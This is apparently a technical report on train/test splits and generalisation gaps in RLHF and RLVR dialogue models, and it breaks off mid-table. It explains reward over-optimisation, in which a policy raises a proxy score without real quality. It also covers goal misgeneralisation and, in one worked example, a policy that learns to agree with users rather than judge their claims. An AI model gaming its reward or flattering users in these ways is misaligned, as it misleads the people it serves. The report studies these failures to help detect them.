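# Train and Test Splits for Dialogue Models and Reward Models Trained with Reinforcement Learning

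## What is trained, and what a split can hold out

A train and test split divides data into one part that a model learns from and another that its developers measure it on. This is more complicated for dialogue models, the language models that answer people in conversation, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write responses like those that earned high rewards. If the average reward on the training prompts rises, the model may be giving users better answers, or it may have fitted those particular prompts or learned to raise a score that only partly tracks what users want. To tell these cases apart, developers need held-out data, which they keep out of every stage of training and do not use to choose settings or checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

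### From a chat prompt to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lays out the standard procedure. Its online version, the RLHF Book, includes a prompt that helps illustrate the procedure, in which a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A model that has only been pretrained on web text tends to continue a message like this, perhaps with more of the same web page, rather than answer it.

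In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to prompts and the model learns to imitate those answers. InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that set the pattern for later work, used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

The next stage collects preferences. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the panicking user two answers. One is blunt: practise, sleep, stop overthinking. The other sympathises, then suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across. A labeller, someone paid to compare responses, marks the better one, and the two answers with that mark form a preference pair. From many such pairs a reward model learns to give any response a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts here and had labellers rank between four and nine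 responses to each. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between the rewards for two responses is the log odds that a labeller prefers the first. If a sympathetic answer scores 1.2 and a blunt one 0.2 (invented numbers), the reward model predicts that 73% of labellers would choose the sympathetic one. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

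Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model under training, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. The training program draws a prompt from a pool (31,000 prompts in InstructGPT), the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses likelier. The full objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

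Here KL divergence measures, in nats (units of information), how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy learns to raise a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what users want. The gold reward is the best available measure of what users want and is kept out of training. It usually comes from human ratings, or from a stronger scorer in their place.

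A newer variant replaces the reward model with a program. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy receives a reward only when the program confirms that the response is correct. The method suits mathematics best, but it also covers instructions that a program can check. If the panicking user asks for an answer of under fifty words, a program can count the words. It can't check whether the advice calms the user, so in dialogue this reward is also a proxy.

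Current recipes mix these methods. According to Lambert, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. He also reports that developers built several 2026 models by training separate specialists and then merging their skills into one model. Each added stage has its own prompts, and a test prompt is held out only if no stage used it.

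### Why this differs from classification

An image classifier can be tested by comparing its labels with the correct ones. If it labels 95% of unseen photographs correctly, it should do about as well in use, so long as the photographs there resemble those in the test. A dialogue model's responses can't be checked this way. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives two commercial chatbots the same request, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and asks his audience which poem is better. People can reasonably disagree. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that RLHF is especially useful where a gold metric is difficult or impossible to define. Testing is difficult for the same reason, because a held-out prompt does not come with a correct response, and a person or an automated judge has to assess the policy's response.

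Unlike a classifier's photographs, a policy's training data also changes during training, because the policy writes its own responses and each update alters what it writes. The reward model, however, learned from responses by the earlier, fine-tuned model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a consequence of this shift and argues that standard RLHF may fail to reach an optimal policy even with unlimited training data. If that is right, adding more examples of the same kind, the usual remedy for overfitting, will not fix over-optimisation. The paper instead proposes retraining the reward model in stages, giving more weight to pairs that resemble what the current policy writes.

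The scorer has a training set of its own and can generalise badly from it, because the reward has to come from data. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process in which everything is known except the reward: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. InstructGPT shows how much the choice of scorer matters. During supervised fine-tuning, the loss on validation data began to worsen after one pass through the demonstrations, which is usually a sign to stop. Ouyang and colleagues trained for sixteen passes anyway, because further training improved both the reward model's score and human ratings. Testing on new examples could not by itself have settled whether to trust the loss or the scores.

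### What developers can hold out

Since prompts, responses, preferences and scorer all enter training, developers can hold out more than one kind of thing.

| Held out | A test built on the presentation prompt | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Messages from other anxious users, absent from the training pool | The policy fitted its training prompts |
| Preference pairs | Comparisons that the reward model never saw | The reward model fitted its own pairs or labellers |
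| Models that wrote the responses | Pairs written by other models, or by the trained policy | The reward model learned one model's habits of writing |
| Scorer | Human raters or a second reward model grade the same responses | The policy raised the score more than the quality |
| User | A different person, or a different simulated user (a program that plays the human side), continues the conversation | The policy adapted to one kind of partner |

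For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split prompts by user ID, so that no customer in the test set had contributed to training, and also hired a separate group of labellers who produced no training data. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues reserved a set of benchmarks and did not look at the scores on it while choosing data, algorithms and settings. This prevented the reserved benchmarks from influencing the model through its developers' decisions, which can happen even when a benchmark is never used in training.

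Almost all earlier RLHF work, though, tested models on new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, according to Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They used both an in-distribution test set (held-out inputs from the training source) and shifted test sets, whose inputs differ from the training inputs in a known way. For example, a summariser trained on Reddit posts also had to summarise news articles.

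### Three gaps between the training score and use

A little notation connects these tests. Take one finished policy $\pi$ and let $J(P,r)$ be the average reward $r$ of its responses to prompts from $P$:

$$J(P,r)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

In practice developers estimate it by sampling one or more responses to each of a few hundred or thousand prompts and averaging the scores. The number that training reports is $J(P_{\text{train}},r_{\text{proxy}})$. The number that matters to users is $J(P_{\text{use}},r_{\text{gold}})$. Between them lie two quantities that a developer can measure on held-out prompts from the training source, and the difference splits accordingly:

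$$\begin{aligned}
J(P_{\text{train}},r_{\text{proxy}})-J(P_{\text{use}},r_{\text{gold}})
&=\big[J(P_{\text{train}},r_{\text{proxy}})-J(P_{\text{test}},r_{\text{proxy}})\big] && \text{(prompt gap)}\\
&+\big[J(P_{\text{test}},r_{\text{proxy}})-J(P_{\text{test}},r_{\text{gold}})\big] && \text{(reward gap)}\\
&+\big[J(P_{\text{test}},r_{\text{gold}})-J(P_{\text{use}},r_{\text{gold}})\big] && \text{(shift gap)}
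\end{aligned}$$

The middle terms cancel, so the sum is exact. The literature has no settled names for the three, and the ones used here were coined for this report.

This example illustrates the arithmetic with invented figures. Each reward is a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a scorer ranks the policy's response above a fixed response from the fine-tuned starting model.

| Prompts | Scorer | Win rate (invented) |
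|---|---|---|
| Training | Proxy | 80 |
| Held-out, same source | Proxy | 77 |
| Held-out, same source | Gold | 65 |
| In use | Gold | 58 |

The training score overstates how well the policy performs in use by 22 points, the sum of gaps of 3, 12 and 7 points. A developer who tested only on new prompts with the old reward model would find the 3-point gap and miss the other 19 points.

Subtracting one reward from the other makes sense only if they share a scale. A raw reward-model score has an arbitrary zero and human raters may use a scale from 1 to 7, so the difference between the two scores would mean nothing. Expressing both as win rates against the same baseline responses solves this, and Ouyang and colleagues reported their human evaluations in that form. Rescaling one reward until its average matches the other's on the policy's own test responses would be a mistake, because it forces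 the reward gap to zero.

The size of each gap also depends on whether the scorer or the prompts change first. The calculation above changes the scorer first, then moves to prompts from real use. Suppose the proxy win rate on prompts from real use is 74. Changing the prompts first gives a shift gap of 3 (77 to 74) and a reward gap of 16 (74 to 58). The total is still 22, but four points have moved from the shift gap to the reward gap, because in this example the reward model is less accurate on unfamiliar prompts. Neither order is the correct one, but a comparison between two policies should use the same order for both. Gaps can also be negative, so a small total may hide two large errors that offset each other.

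The closest published relative is a bound and not an exact sum. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the distance between a policy's measured proxy objective and its true objective is at most a sampling error, plus a reward shift error, plus an error from the common practice of capping extreme values in the KL penalty. Their reward shift error is the size of the reward gap, and they bound it by a product:

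$$\text{reward shift error}\;\le\; C\times\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on data like its training data, and $C$ grows as the policy's prompts and responses move away from that data. With an error of 4 points on familiar data and $C=3$ (invented values again), the reward gap could reach 12. The coefficient $C$ is at most the product of one factor for changed prompts and another for changed responses, so a reward model can fail on a familiar prompt just because the policy now writes differently. The framework draws evaluation and deployment prompts from the same distribution, so it has no separate shift gap.

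The sampling term can be large when the test set is small. For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving the KL penalty aside, Tang and colleagues' bound with 1,000 test prompts allows an error of about 4.3 points at 95% confidence, no matter how many responses the developer samples per prompt. That is larger than the prompt gap in the example. The bound is a worst case and actual errors are usually smaller, but a 3-point difference on a few hundred prompts is still weak evidence.

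### Overfitting and over-optimisation

The prompt gap corresponds to overfitting and the reward gap to over-optimisation, two failures that are easy to confuse. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that an overfitted model memorises training examples and does worse on new ones, with the same measure applied to both. In over-optimisation, the model improves on the proxy, even on new examples, but "the metric itself was never quite right." Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

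Suppose the reward model slightly overvalues long, confident reassurance. An over-optimised policy will send the panicking user six warm paragraphs, and will do the same for an anxious user whose prompt is new to it. The reward model scores both responses highly, so the prompt gap is close to zero. An ordinary prompt split, which compares proxy reward on old and new prompts, would therefore show excellent generalisation. The policy's ability to earn high proxy reward does generalise, but detecting that the reward model overvalues these responses requires a different scorer.

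Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward signal is itself a learned model. This is best read as a claim about training pushed far enough, since useful gains can come first. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, in 85% of comparisons on prompts from held-out customers. A reward gap alone does not prove over-optimisation. The policy in the worked example beats its starting model 65% of the time by the gold measure, so training helped, though by less than the proxy indicated. An earlier checkpoint could show whether over-optimisation occurred. If the gold win rate were 68% halfway through training and then fell to 65% while the proxy kept rising, the second half of the run would have made the policy worse. Experiments that track both scores have found this pattern.

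Overfitting in the reward model can also lead to over-optimisation in the policy. A reward model can overfit its preference pairs by learning quirks of the particular responses and labellers behind them. The policy then trains against those quirks on every prompt, old or new. Held-out prompts for the policy will not reveal this problem, but held-out preference pairs for the reward model may reveal it before reinforcement learning begins.

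## Why scores on training prompts overstate what was learned

A high score on training prompts can overstate what the policy learned for two reasons. The policy may have memorised good responses to those particular prompts and do worse on new prompts from the same source. Or it may have learned a rule that earns high rewards on every prompt of that kind but fails when users send different kinds of prompts. Researchers studied both problems in game-playing agents before studying them in language models. The problems are easy to see in games because a program can generate as many new levels as a test needs.

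### Memorised prompts

The basic training step shows how memorisation comes about. The policy samples a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $A$, the advantage, is how far the response's reward is above or below the policy's usual reward on that prompt. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to produce the same response to that prompt again, and a negative one makes it less likely. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes such updates as supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own responses, with a signed weight on each. The formula includes only the current prompt and response, so whether other prompts benefit depends on how much of the change carries over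 to them.

In the worst case, none of the improvement on training prompts carries over to new ones. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove some of their theorems for a "tabular" policy, which has a separate parameter for every combination of prompt and response. Training such a policy on the panicking user's message would change only its answer to that message. If its win rate rose from 50 to 80 on the training prompts, it would stay at 50 on new ones, a prompt gap of 30 points. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that makes one answer more sympathetic will probably make others more sympathetic too. But a large network can also learn to give one exact answer to one exact message, which raises the training score just as much.

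*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) was an early systematic study of the problem in standard reinforcement learning agents. Zhang and colleagues used computer-generated mazes and concluded that the agents could overfit in various ways. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), the agents had a high capacity to memorise the specific mazes in a training set. Two common precautions, random starts and "sticky" actions (sometimes repeating the agent's last move), often failed to prevent this.

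Cobbe and colleagues built a game called CoinRun to measure the effect. The character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the right. One generator builds both training and test levels from random seeds, and a test level almost never matches a training level. They trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million time steps. They measured how often each agent reached the coin over 10,000 episodes, and repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the average percentage of successful episodes for some of these sets and for two kinds of neural network.

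| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

A developer who chose among the three-layer agents by training score would pick the one trained on 100 levels, but the agent trained on unlimited levels scores 23 points higher on new levels. The deeper network had more capacity but did not memorise more. When trained on 4,000 levels, its scores on training and new levels differed by less than 2 points, compared with almost 12 for the three-layer network.

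Smaller training sets can lead to even worse generalization. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on a single level of the game Zelda came close to the maximum score on that level, but often scored lower than a random policy on other levels.

### Rules that fit the same prompts

The coin was at the far right of every CoinRun level, in both training and testing. An agent that runs right while avoiding obstacles would collect it as reliably as one that looks for it, so a test score of 98% is not evidence that the agent learned to look for coins.

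Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training agents with the coin in its usual place and then moving it to random positions. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and define it by two conditions: the agent earns a low reward in the new setting, and its behaviour there is more probable under a model of agents that pursue some reward than under a model of unoptimised policies. The second condition excludes an agent that fails because it keeps running into monsters.

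A raw score can hide the failure even after the coin has moved, because an agent running right will often bump into it. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with 100,000 training levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. According to the paper, the difference plausibly came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and the agent kept going to the right after missing a coin.

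Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when that goal correlates with the reward in training and is easier to learn, because it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. "Move right" relies on simpler features than "find the coin". Developers might not anticipate the substitute. In a maze experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both "reach lines" and "reach yellow things" fitted its training perfectly, so the training score could not show which goal it had learned.

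More varied training data can prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over its rightmost 20%. But the amount of variety needed differs between tasks. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until they spread the cheese over a fairly large region.

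The same ambiguity can arise with a dialogue policy. Suppose it trains on messages in which users state a belief and ask whether it is true, and an error-free checker rewards correct replies. If the user is right in every message, "agree with the user" and "be correct" produce the same replies and earn the same rewards. Training or testing on more such messages can't show which rule the policy has learned.

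A policy can even earn more reward by agreeing with users than by judging each claim itself. In this invented example, users are right in 95% of the training messages, while the policy's own judgment would be right 90% of the time.

| Messages | Users who are right | Score for agreeing | Score for judging the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 95% | 95 | 90 |
| Held-out, same source | 95% | 95 | 90 |
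| In use | 60% | 60 | 90 |

Reinforcement learning would favour agreement even though every reward was correct. The agreeing policy has no prompt gap, and it has no reward gap because the checker makes no errors. Its whole loss of 35 points is a shift gap, which only a test with more mistaken users would reveal. A policy could also learn a mixture, such as agreeing unless it is fairly sure the user is wrong, but training would still have tuned its threshold to users who are nearly always right.

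The example also suggests that the 2% figure from CoinRun may be too optimistic for dialogue. An agent that aims for the coin can nearly always get it, so it loses little reward by aiming. Judging claims is harder, and in this example users must be wrong more than 10% of the time for judging to earn more reward than agreeing.

### Prompt gaps in language models

Two direct comparisons in language models found small prompt gaps, although results from CoinRun suggest that a policy trained on a few thousand prompts should have a large one.

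Razin and colleagues split the training set of UltraFeedback, a standard collection of prompts with ranked responses, using 80% for the reward models and the rest for reinforcement learning. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters made six passes over the reinforcement learning prompts. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and recorded both the proxy reward and a gold reward from a separate high-quality reward model. They describe the policies' results on UltraFeedback's test prompts as "nearly identical" to the training results, so they report only the training results. They attribute the similarity to the small number of passes.

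In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models to write outputs that obey a formal grammar. The tasks were translating English into a written notation for sign language, classifying scientific abstracts, and extracting names from sentences. A one-billion-parameter model made two passes over 2,000 to 4,000 inputs per task, and its training and test curves stayed close throughout. These tasks are very different from open conversation, and two passes at a low learning rate gave the model little opportunity to memorise the inputs. Still, the training sets were no larger than those that produced train-test gaps of 12 points or more in the three-layer CoinRun agents.

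With RLVR on a single mathematics problem, the training score can even understate what the policy learns. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that accuracy on the training problem levelled off before step 100, while accuracy on test problems continued to rise. By contrast, the Zelda agents that practised on one level often did worse than random play on other levels. The language model probably generalised better because it could already do much of the mathematics, and practice on one problem made it use that ability more reliably. Exposure to test problems in pretraining can also inflate test accuracy.

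The policy eventually overfit. The training program sampled the problem 1,024 times at every step, and after millions of responses the policy was surrounding a correct calculation with long, unintelligible text in several languages. Its answers to test problems remained normal and accurate. The researchers found the damage by comparing the responses, since it could not be detected from accuracy alone. The continued improvement may also occur only with tiny training sets. With a larger set of problems, test performance began to drop before training accuracy had levelled off.

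Ye and colleagues found a mismatch between training reward and test accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained both with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They compared standard GRPO with a version in which, every ten steps, they took the total change in the model's weights since the start and kept only its strongest component (a rank-1 matrix).

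Standard GRPO earned much higher rewards on the training prompts but had only a marginal advantage on the test questions, which for Countdown were the last 1,000 in the dataset. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting, because an acceptable test score hides the fact that the training gains did not generalise.

Ye and colleagues compare average training reward with test accuracy, and they plot the curves without printing the values. If they had scored both sets of prompts the same way, standard GRPO's leads over the modified version on the two sets would show how much the prompt gaps differ. For example, a lead of 20 points on training prompts and 2 on test prompts (invented figures) would mean that standard GRPO's prompt gap was 18 points larger. The modified version also did clearly worse on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, so it must have lost more than memorised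 answers. The experiment makes hidden overfitting in RLVR plausible, but how large the effect is remains uncertain.

### What governs the size of the gap

The number of distinct prompts matters, but how many are enough depends on the task. With 16,000 CoinRun levels, the deeper network's gap between training and new levels was 0.3 points. Cobbe and colleagues also trained a similar network, with added memory, to navigate random mazes. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99.2% of those mazes and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes.

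The number of passes over the prompts probably explains much of the contrast between games and language models. The CoinRun agent with unlimited levels trained on about 2 million levels. If the other agents played a similar number of episodes, the agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times. Razin and colleagues made six passes over their prompts, and Tuccio and colleagues made two. A language model also starts from a pretrained network that already gives sensible answers, while the game-playing agents had to learn everything from their levels.

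More passes over the training prompts can also open a gap between training and held-out success in language models. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics problems for 20 passes, with eight responses per problem in each pass. Success on training and held-out problems rose together for the first five passes. After that, training success climbed from 68.7% to 77.1% while held-out success stayed at around 72%. Because the model did better on held-out problems than on training problems after five passes, the two sets probably differed in difficulty or in how the researchers sampled the answers. The change in the gap, about 8 points, is therefore more informative than the final gap of 5.

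The later passes also made the policy less likely to solve a problem when given many attempts, a decline that average accuracy did not show. On two harder benchmarks, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while the chance of solving it in one attempt barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the policy concentrating on fewer ways of reaching an answer.

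Errors in the reward add to the prompt gap if they are specific to individual prompts. Suppose the policy tries eight equally good responses to each training prompt, and the reward model's score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. If the policy learns to give whichever response scored highest, its training score rises by the expected maximum of the eight errors:

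$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(e_1,\ldots,e_8)\big]\approx 1.42\,s.$$

The policy hasn't been trained on the scorer's errors for a new prompt, so they don't raise its expected score there, and the prompt gap is $1.42\,s$. A wrong reference answer in RLVR has a similar effect, since learning it raises the score on that prompt only. Repeated passes make this kind of memorisation easier if the scorer makes the same error each time, as a fixed reward model does. If a judge's errors vary between passes, they favour different responses and largely cancel out.

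Cobbe and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Amy Zhang, Ballas and Pineau used random rewards to measure memorisation. In their own experiments, Cobbe and colleagues sometimes replaced a CoinRun agent's chosen move with a random one. This improved its test scores, probably because a memorised sequence of moves stops working once interrupted.

An error that applies to every prompt, like the overvalued reassurance described earlier, widens the reward gap instead and leaves the prompt gap unchanged. A small prompt gap, which is common when developers use thousands of varied prompts and few passes over them, therefore doesn't indicate how large the reward gap or the shift gap is. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training and test results nearly coincided, but the gold reward could still fall if training against a proxy went on long enough. Tuccio and colleagues' training and test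 curves also stayed close when they rewarded the policy only for outputs to which the original model assigned high probability. With that reward, the one-billion-parameter model's score for classifying held-out abstracts fell from 0.384 before training to 0.288 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

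## How prompts and tasks are divided

A small prompt gap is reassuring only if the held-out prompts are new to the policy, which depends on how developers split the prompts. Two messages with no sentences in common can still come from the same conversation, user or template. A policy trained on one of them then has an advantage on the other that it will not have with a new user.

### Making the split

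Developers first choose the unit of splitting, which must stay entirely within either the training set or the test set. It can be a single prompt, a conversation, a user, a source document that several prompts ask about, a topic, a template (a reusable instruction such as "answer in under N words") or an entire skill. The right choice depends on what will be new to the model when it is used. If the model will serve people who contributed no training data, the unit should be the user, as in InstructGPT's split by user ID. If it will answer questions about new documents, all questions about one document should go in the same set.

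If the unit of division is a single turn, a training prompt can contain material from the test set. Suppose the panicking presenter sends the model ten messages and gets ten replies. Developers can make ten examples from this conversation, where example $k$ contains the user's first $k$ messages and the first $k-1$ replies, and the policy has to write the next reply. In the ninth message, the user asks for an opening sentence. If example 9 goes into the test set and example 10 into the training set, the training prompt contains the request for an opening sentence, a reply to it, and the user's reaction to that reply.

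This would happen to most of the test set. If each turn goes into training with probability 0.8, independently of the others, turn $k$ escapes only when all $10-k$ later turns also land in the test set. The chance that it leaks is

$$P(\text{leak})=1-0.2^{\,10-k},$$

which is 80% for turn 9 and more than 99% for each of the first seven turns. Turn 10 has no later turn to leak into, but nearly all of its earlier messages will be in the training data anyway. The average over the ten turns is 87.5%. Splitting by conversation reduces it to zero.

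The damage from a leak depends on the stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning often trains on every reply in a conversation, so the policy could learn the test answer word for word. The leak is weaker in reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy only for its own new reply. But the policy has still trained on this user's problem, and that would raise its test score.

After choosing the unit, developers label every prompt with its group. A prompt may belong to several groups, such as one user's messages and all uses of a template. To keep both kinds of group whole, developers would have to merge any groups that share a prompt, and a popular template can link thousands of users into one group that takes up most of the pool. It is usually more practical to choose one unit for the main test and build a second test set for the other. Developers also remove near duplicates before dividing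 the prompts, since two users may have pasted in the same text.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) describe a simple way to split tasks by topic. In their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, a model drafts a document on a given topic while obeying a list of constraints. They took 4,000 topics from Wikipedia and used a hash function to convert each topic's ID into a number between 0 and 1. The function always gives the same number for the same ID but otherwise behaves like a random draw. The 100 topics with numbers below 0.025 became the test set, and the other 3,900 became the training set. The benchmark has ten versions with different numbers and arrangements of constraints, and a topic stays on the same side of the split in all of them, even when the program fails to generate some of the tasks. Such failures removed 34 of the 100 test topics from the versions with long outlines but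 only 10 from those with no outline, so the long versions test only the topics for which the program could generate long-outline tasks.

Last, developers freeze the test set by storing the list of test IDs and no longer using test scores to make decisions. Clear labels help prevent confusion about which data was used for training. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) tests models on 541 prompts from a file named "ifeval-train.jsonl", and has to explain that the name records where the file came from and does not mean anyone trained on it.

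Grouping has a cost, because 1,000 test turns from 100 conversations contain less information than 1,000 unrelated prompts. If each conversation supplies $m$ turns and the scores within a conversation have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of prompts is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If each dialogue has ten turns and the correlation between turns in the same dialogue is 0.5 (an invented value), 1,000 turns provide about as much information as 182 independent prompts. Splitting by turn would not avoid this loss.

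### Separate parts for each stage of training

A full RLHF pipeline needs five sets of prompts: one each for supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training, policy training, validation (choosing settings and checkpoints) and final testing. Overlaps between these sets hide different problems, depending on which sets share prompts.

| Overlap between | What it would hide |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and policy training | How much of the reward comes from answers the model had already copied |
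| Reward-model training and policy training | How much less accurate the reward model is on prompts it has never seen |
| Reward-model training and final test | Part of the reward gap, since the reward model is at its best on these prompts |
| Policy training and final test | The prompt gap |
| Validation and final test | The luck involved in picking the best checkpoint |

Overlap between training stages is the least harmful kind, and developers sometimes accept it to reuse good prompts. In Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used the same 9,500 expert-written prompts and 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, for supervised fine-tuning and the preference stage that followed.

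Overlap with the final test set is more serious and can occur at any stage. Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3, used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on Tülu 2, states that the preference data, UltraFeedback, included prompts from TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test that the project also used for evaluation. Checking only the fine-tuning data would have missed the overlap.

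The validation set is separate from the test set because choosing the checkpoint with the highest score favors checkpoints that were lucky on that set. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will then be about 3.1 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller. Lambert and colleagues evaluated their 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps of its last training stage and chose the checkpoint that did best on two benchmarks, MATH and IFEval, so its published scores on those two are validation scores.

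### What different splits test

Suppose the training prompts include requests to calm a nervous presenter in under fifty words. The table shows a possible test prompt for each kind of split.

| Split by | Example of a test prompt | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompt | Another nervous presenter, under fifty words | The policy can handle more of the same |
| Topic | Someone nervous about a driving test, under fifty words | The behaviour carries over to new subjects |
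| Template | A nervous presenter who wants no word used twice | The policy can follow new instructions of a familiar kind |
| Skill | A nervous presenter who wants the talk translated | Training on one ability helped another |
| Date | Any message sent after data collection ended | The policy keeps up with changes in what users ask |

The first four splits are listed roughly from weakest test to strongest. A date split has no fixed place among them, because later messages mix familiar requests with new topics and skills in unknown proportions. It comes closest to real use, but you can't tell from a low score which change caused the trouble. If the messages were written after the model's pretraining data was collected, a date split also ensures that they weren't in that data.

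The choice of split can affect whether a training method appears to work. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on LIFT-Train, the training half of their data. Its score rose from 42.3 to 82.2 on LIFT-Bench, which has new topics but the same kinds of constraint. On IFBench, a benchmark of short requests with mostly unfamiliar constraints, it rose only from 27.0 to 27.8. The two benchmarks differ in more than their constraints, but a developer who tested only on new topics would have seen a gain of about 40 points and had no reason to expect a much smaller one on IFBench.

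Leaving out one kind of task during training gives a more controlled measurement, provided there is a second policy that trained on everything. The share of the gain that transfers is

$$\frac{S_{\text{left out}}-S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{included}}-S_{\text{start}}},$$

where all three scores are for the omitted kind of task. Some LIFT tasks have an outline and attach each constraint to one section ("structured"), while others apply every constraint to the whole document ("flat"). On flat tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 60.4 before training, 80.5 after training on structured tasks only, and 89.6 after training on a mixture of the same size, so about 69% of the gain transferred. In the other direction, training on flat tasks produced about 47% of the possible gain on structured ones.

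Transfer between conversation formats can also be uneven. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either on single requests with constraints or on conversations in which the user asks the model to rewrite an earlier answer to fit a constraint. On single requests from IFBench, the policy trained on single requests scored 45.9, while the one trained on rewriting scored 34.7. A policy trained on a mixture of both scored 54.8. Developers who train on only one conversation format should therefore test the others separately.

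### Development and unseen evaluations in Tülu 3

While building Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used a development suite of benchmarks to guide their decisions and reserved an unseen suite, matched to it by skill. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's scores after supervised fine-tuning and at the end of training.

| Skill | Development benchmark | Fine-tuned → final | Unseen benchmark | Fine-tuned → final |
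|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 65.9 → 68.2 | GPQA | 31.9 → 35.7 |
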